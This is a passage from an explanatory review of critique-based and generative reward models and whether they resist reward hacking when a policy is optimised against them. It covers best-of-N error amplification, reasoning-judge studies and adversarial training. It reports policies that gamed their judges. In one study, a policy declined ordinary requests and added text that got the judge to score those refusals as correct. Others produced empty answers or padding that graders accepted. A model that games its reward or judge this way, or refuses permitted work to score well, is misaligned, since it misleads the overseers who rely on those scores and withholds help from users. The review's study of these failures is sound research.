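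The reward for human-like critiques also raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, but only by about 1.9 points on average. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, reports a larger effect. Its method, which rewards both correct verdicts and reasons that agree with human judgement, scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82% on JudgeBench, and beat training on verdicts alone by an average of 5%. EnGRICH's gains on RM-Bench were only about one to two points. Supervising the critique therefore seems to help on a benchmark where style can mislead, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

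All of these methods need a reliable way to judge the reasons a critique gives, and language models are poor at this unaided. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' verdicts on whether 49 critiques were correct with its researchers' own labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the labels on 73% and GPT-5 mini on 49%. When the models instead compared the main points of each critique with those of a human-written one, agreement rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is tiny, but the gaps are large, and they suggest some caution about the version of Critic-RM in which the model rates its own critiques. That version did score higher on Chat Hard than the version that summarised them, so self-rating may still be useful for picking the better critiques from a set.

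### Does the score follow the critique?

A bad critique matters less if the reward model's judgment can differ from it. When the verdict is part of the same text as the critique, the two usually match, though Con-J's output sometimes contradicted itself. A scalar head can more easily produce a score that conflicts with the critique, as CLoud's did in the example about reciprocals.

Critiques clearly have some influence on scalar heads. Critiques from LLaMA-2 7B Chat made Ye and colleagues' 7B reward model 15 points worse, which could not have happened if the model had not used them. CLoud's results also depended on whose critiques its head was trained on, and would have depended on this much less if the head had not used the critiques. But both experiments compare separate training runs, so they don't separate the effect of reading a critique at scoring time from the effect of having trained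 on critiques.

Researchers could separate the two by swapping the critiques given to a trained reward model. In the dinner example, the chickpea response would get the critique about the oven, and the lasagne would get the one about missing quantities. A head that relied entirely on critiques would then prefer the lasagne, while one that ignored them would give both responses the same scores as before. Researchers could also make a smaller change, such as deleting the sentence about the oven, to see how much of the score depends on that fault.

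For robustness, the most useful head would rely on a critique when it identifies a specific fault and discount it when it offers only general praise. Following every critique would reproduce all of the critic's mistakes, including its bias toward polished responses, while ignoring critiques would make the head just a scalar reward model with a longer input. Training on the critic's own critiques, as CLoud does, should encourage this selective reliance, but only if the data include pairs where the critic's praise was undeserved. Critic-RM filters out many of these pairs.

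## Does the advantage last when a policy is optimised against the reward model?

Nobody has yet shown that critiques protect a reward model for long once a policy is optimised against it. Ye and colleagues did not train a policy. Critiques helped a little when reward models picked the best of 16 responses. In reinforcement learning, judges that write out their reasoning did better than judges that don't in one detailed study, but worse in another. In the study where they did better, the most successful policy had learned to deceive its judge.

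### From a rare error to a common one

Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, so an error that is rare on a fixed set of response pairs can become common. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a policy's responses are poor but contain wording that always earns the highest scores. On a benchmark of typical responses, these would lower the reward model's accuracy by a few points at most. Best-of-N sampling selects the highest-scoring of N responses, so it would select one of these poor responses whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98^N.

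| Samples (N) | Bad choice if 2% are overrated | Bad choice if 0.5% are overrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 8% | 2% |
| 16 | 28% | 8% |
| 64 | 73% | 27% |
| 256 | 99% | 72% |

Critiques that exposed three-quarters of the overrated responses would move the reward model from the middle column to the last one. This would help, but the same damage returns when N is four times larger. The gain would also shrink if the policy found wording that the critic wrongly praises.

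In reinforcement learning, the policy also learns to write overrated responses more often, so the 2% rises. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites earlier experiments in which the gap between reward and true quality grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, argue that errors in grading with written criteria only add noise when the set of responses is fixed, but that in training a systematic error gives the policy an incentive to exploit it.

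*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, but that training against it can produce a worse policy than training against a less accurate one. This can happen when the reward model ranks all responses correctly but gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

Real reward models often make mistakes even when they only have to choose between responses. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a leading scalar model ordered 70.0% of pairs correctly, but no model picked the best of four responses more than about 49% of the time.

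### Picking the best of 16

Ankner and colleagues tested CLoud on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 responses to each prompt, and a reward model chose one. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct then compared the chosen response with one from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. With 16 responses to choose from, CLoud's choices won more often than the ordinary scalar reward model's, by 1.84 percentage points when both reward models had 8 billion parameters and by 0.89 points when both had 70 billion. Those margins amount to roughly nine and four extra wins over the 500 prompts.

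Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had also labelled CLoud's training pairs, so if it overrates polish, this test would not reveal the problem.

When Ankner and colleagues trained the scalar head on the larger model's critiques instead of CLoud's own, the win rate at N = 16 fell by 3.31 points at 8 billion parameters and 1.56 points at 70 billion. Both drops are larger than CLoud's lead over a scalar model with no critiques, so this version did worse than the scalar model. Averaging the scores from several critiques did not help.

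Yu and colleagues ran a similar test of Critic-RM on MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters each wrote 16 responses for the reward models to choose from. Both versions of Critic-RM chose better responses than the standard scalar model. The paper reports the scores only in a bar chart whose axis covers less than one point, so the gains were fractions of a point.

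Choosing among 16 responses is mild optimisation, and neither team tested anything stronger. We therefore don't know whether reward and quality would diverge at N = 64 or 256, or whether critiques would delay this.

### Judges that reason, and a policy that deceives them

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested judges under much heavier optimisation. They used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for human judgement. This "gold" judge scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict its scores, some by giving only a number and others by reasoning first. They then trained policies for up to 1,200 steps, using each small judge's scores as the reward, and had the gold judge score the policies' responses to held-out prompts.

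The table shows how well several small judges agreed with the gold judge on fixed responses. A score of 100 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold judge's view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.8 | Severe reward hacking |
| 14B, score only, with written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
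| 4B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 85.9 | Scores kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated the gold judge first | 89.3 | Scores kept rising |

Every policy trained against a score-only judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most reached the highest possible reward from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either. Agreement on fixed responses didn't predict this failure, since the judge with the highest agreement in the table also failed.

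When policies were trained against reasoning judges that had imitated the gold judge, their gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from one of these policies and found that its scores had risen because it declined ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to treat the refusals as correct. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against such manipulation, and several rewritten versions of the instructions also failed to stop it.

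The same strategy worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares responses with a baseline model's on the current version of ArenaHard. The policy was only an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but it scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. Policies that started from two other models did not do as well there.

The gold judge could detect the score-only judges' failures but not those of the reasoning judges, probably because the reasoning judges had learned its blind spots along with its reasoning. A developer who tracked quality with a strong LLM judge would have stopped a training run that used the score-only judges, but might have released a policy trained against the reasoning judges.

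Longer reasoning by the judges improved the policies' gold scores. Reward hacking was worse with judges that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning than with judges that averaged 200, and judges that averaged 982 produced the highest-scoring policies. It's hard to know how much of this improvement was real, given what those policies had learned.

### A study with the opposite result

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge on creative writing. At every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories. The researchers then used the judges to train policies. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge picked one, and the policy was updated to make similar stories more likely. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs of Reddit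 stories labelled by votes.

In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with a verdict-only judge reached a higher peak than the one trained with a reasoning judge. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about two-thirds of comparisons. After their peak, policies trained with reasoning judges fell by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, a policy of the same size peaked around step 320 and a policy twice as large peaked around step 130, possibly because the larger policy learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses sooner.

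More training made the reasoning judge more accurate without making it a better source of reward. An earlier version with 79.2% accuracy on fixed pairs trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

The gold judge's ratings are again open to doubt. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the verdict-only judge's best policy opened with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the best stories from both kinds of training, it picked those from training with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance.

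The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because in both, the judges that did best resembled the gold judge used to measure success. Reasoning judges did best in Liu and colleagues' study, where the gold judge reasoned before scoring, while verdict-only judges did best in Raychev and colleagues' study, where the gold judge gave only verdicts. Raychev and colleagues also trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' study too. Neither study included a scalar head that reads a critique, so CLoud and Critic-RM could behave differently from both kinds of judge.

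### Generative graders in science, maths and writing

A written check can fail very quickly. In *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 100,000 open-ended science questions with several kinds of reward. They tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on an open-ended version of that set.

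| Reward | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 47.5 | 16.3 |
| Generative model's verdict of right or wrong | 42.7 | 9.8 |
| Average over a list of criteria | 48.7 | 18.7 |
| Criteria plus a check of the final answer | 50.8 | 23.6 |

The generative reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and wrote out its reasoning. In an early run, it accepted responses that contained no real answer, and the policy collapsed into producing them within the first pass through the data. In one written check, it quoted a complete answer that wasn't in the response. Chen and colleagues then instructed the model to check that answers were complete. This removed the weakness, but the model still accepted some wrong answers and rejected some good ones.

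The plain list of criteria held up better but rewarded padding, because a longer response can satisfy more items. The best version gives the final answer a weight of 4 and each essential criterion a weight of 1. Suppose a question has four essential criteria and no others. A response that meets all four but gets the answer wrong scores 4/8, or 0.5, and one that meets two and gets the answer right scores 6/8, or 0.75. If only the criteria counted, the two responses would score 1 and 0.5.

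This experiment shows that a model can write a step-by-step assessment and still be easy to exploit. It included no scalar reward model, so it doesn't show that critiques are worse than scalar scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes the same kind of exploitation in mathematics, where some policies earned the maximum reward in training while their test accuracy was close to zero. Even so, policies trained with its final reward design did better on competition problems than policies rewarded for matching known answers.

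One direct comparison favours generative reward models over scalar ones. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a policy trained for creative writing against a scalar model wrote responses 45% longer than those of a policy trained against a generative model, with about seven times as much needless explanation of their own merits. The two policies also used different training algorithms, which may explain some of the difference, and shorter responses aren't necessarily better.

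NVIDIA used a generative reward model with 235 billion parameters to train *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). One reason it gave, citing earlier research, was that such models resist exploitation. But Liu and colleagues point out that earlier studies of reasoning judges mostly used fixed benchmarks and had not systematically tested the judges in policy training.

### Finding the overrated responses first

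Developers can also search for overrated responses before the policy finds them, and train the reward model to score them lower. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their version Adv-RM. It trains a separate policy to write responses on which two reward models disagree. While the target model's score R₁ stays above its average for ordinary responses to the prompt, the searching policy earns

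R₁(x, y) − λR₂(x, y),

where R₂ is the second model's score and λ is usually greater than 1. The best response for this policy is therefore one that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes, which is often a sign that something is wrong with it.

The search worked on three leading scalar reward models. Human annotators judged about 50 pairs for each and confirmed that the models had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of their pairs. The 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model had the 79% rate, despite its high score on Chat Hard. Each model overrated a different kind of plainly defective text.

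Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these responses to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, each paired with an ordinary response labelled as better. They retrained the model from scratch and repeated the process. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary reward model, though in a synthetic test their best quality was only slightly higher.

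The change barely showed on RewardBench, where Chat Hard accuracy rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, or 13 pairs, and overall accuracy rose from 83.3% to 84.0%.

Adv-RM tripled the compute needed for the whole procedure, from 224 to 672 A100 GPU-hours. Each round used 192 GPU-hours to train the searching policy and 32 to retrain the reward model. The method also misses any response that both reward models overrate, and adding many more than 1,000 examples made the final policies worse.

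No published study appears to have combined Adv-RM with critiques. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) also train a policy to search for a reward model's weaknesses, but they detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity instead of a written assessment. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) is closer to a combination, because it adds written descriptions of faults to penalise as training proceeds. The faults for creative writing include dialogue that only sounds profound and several kinds of excessive length.

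A combined method would need to search for responses that the critic wrongly praises, then retrain both the critic and the scalar head. It would also take more compute than Adv-RM, since every response the searching policy tried would need its own critique.
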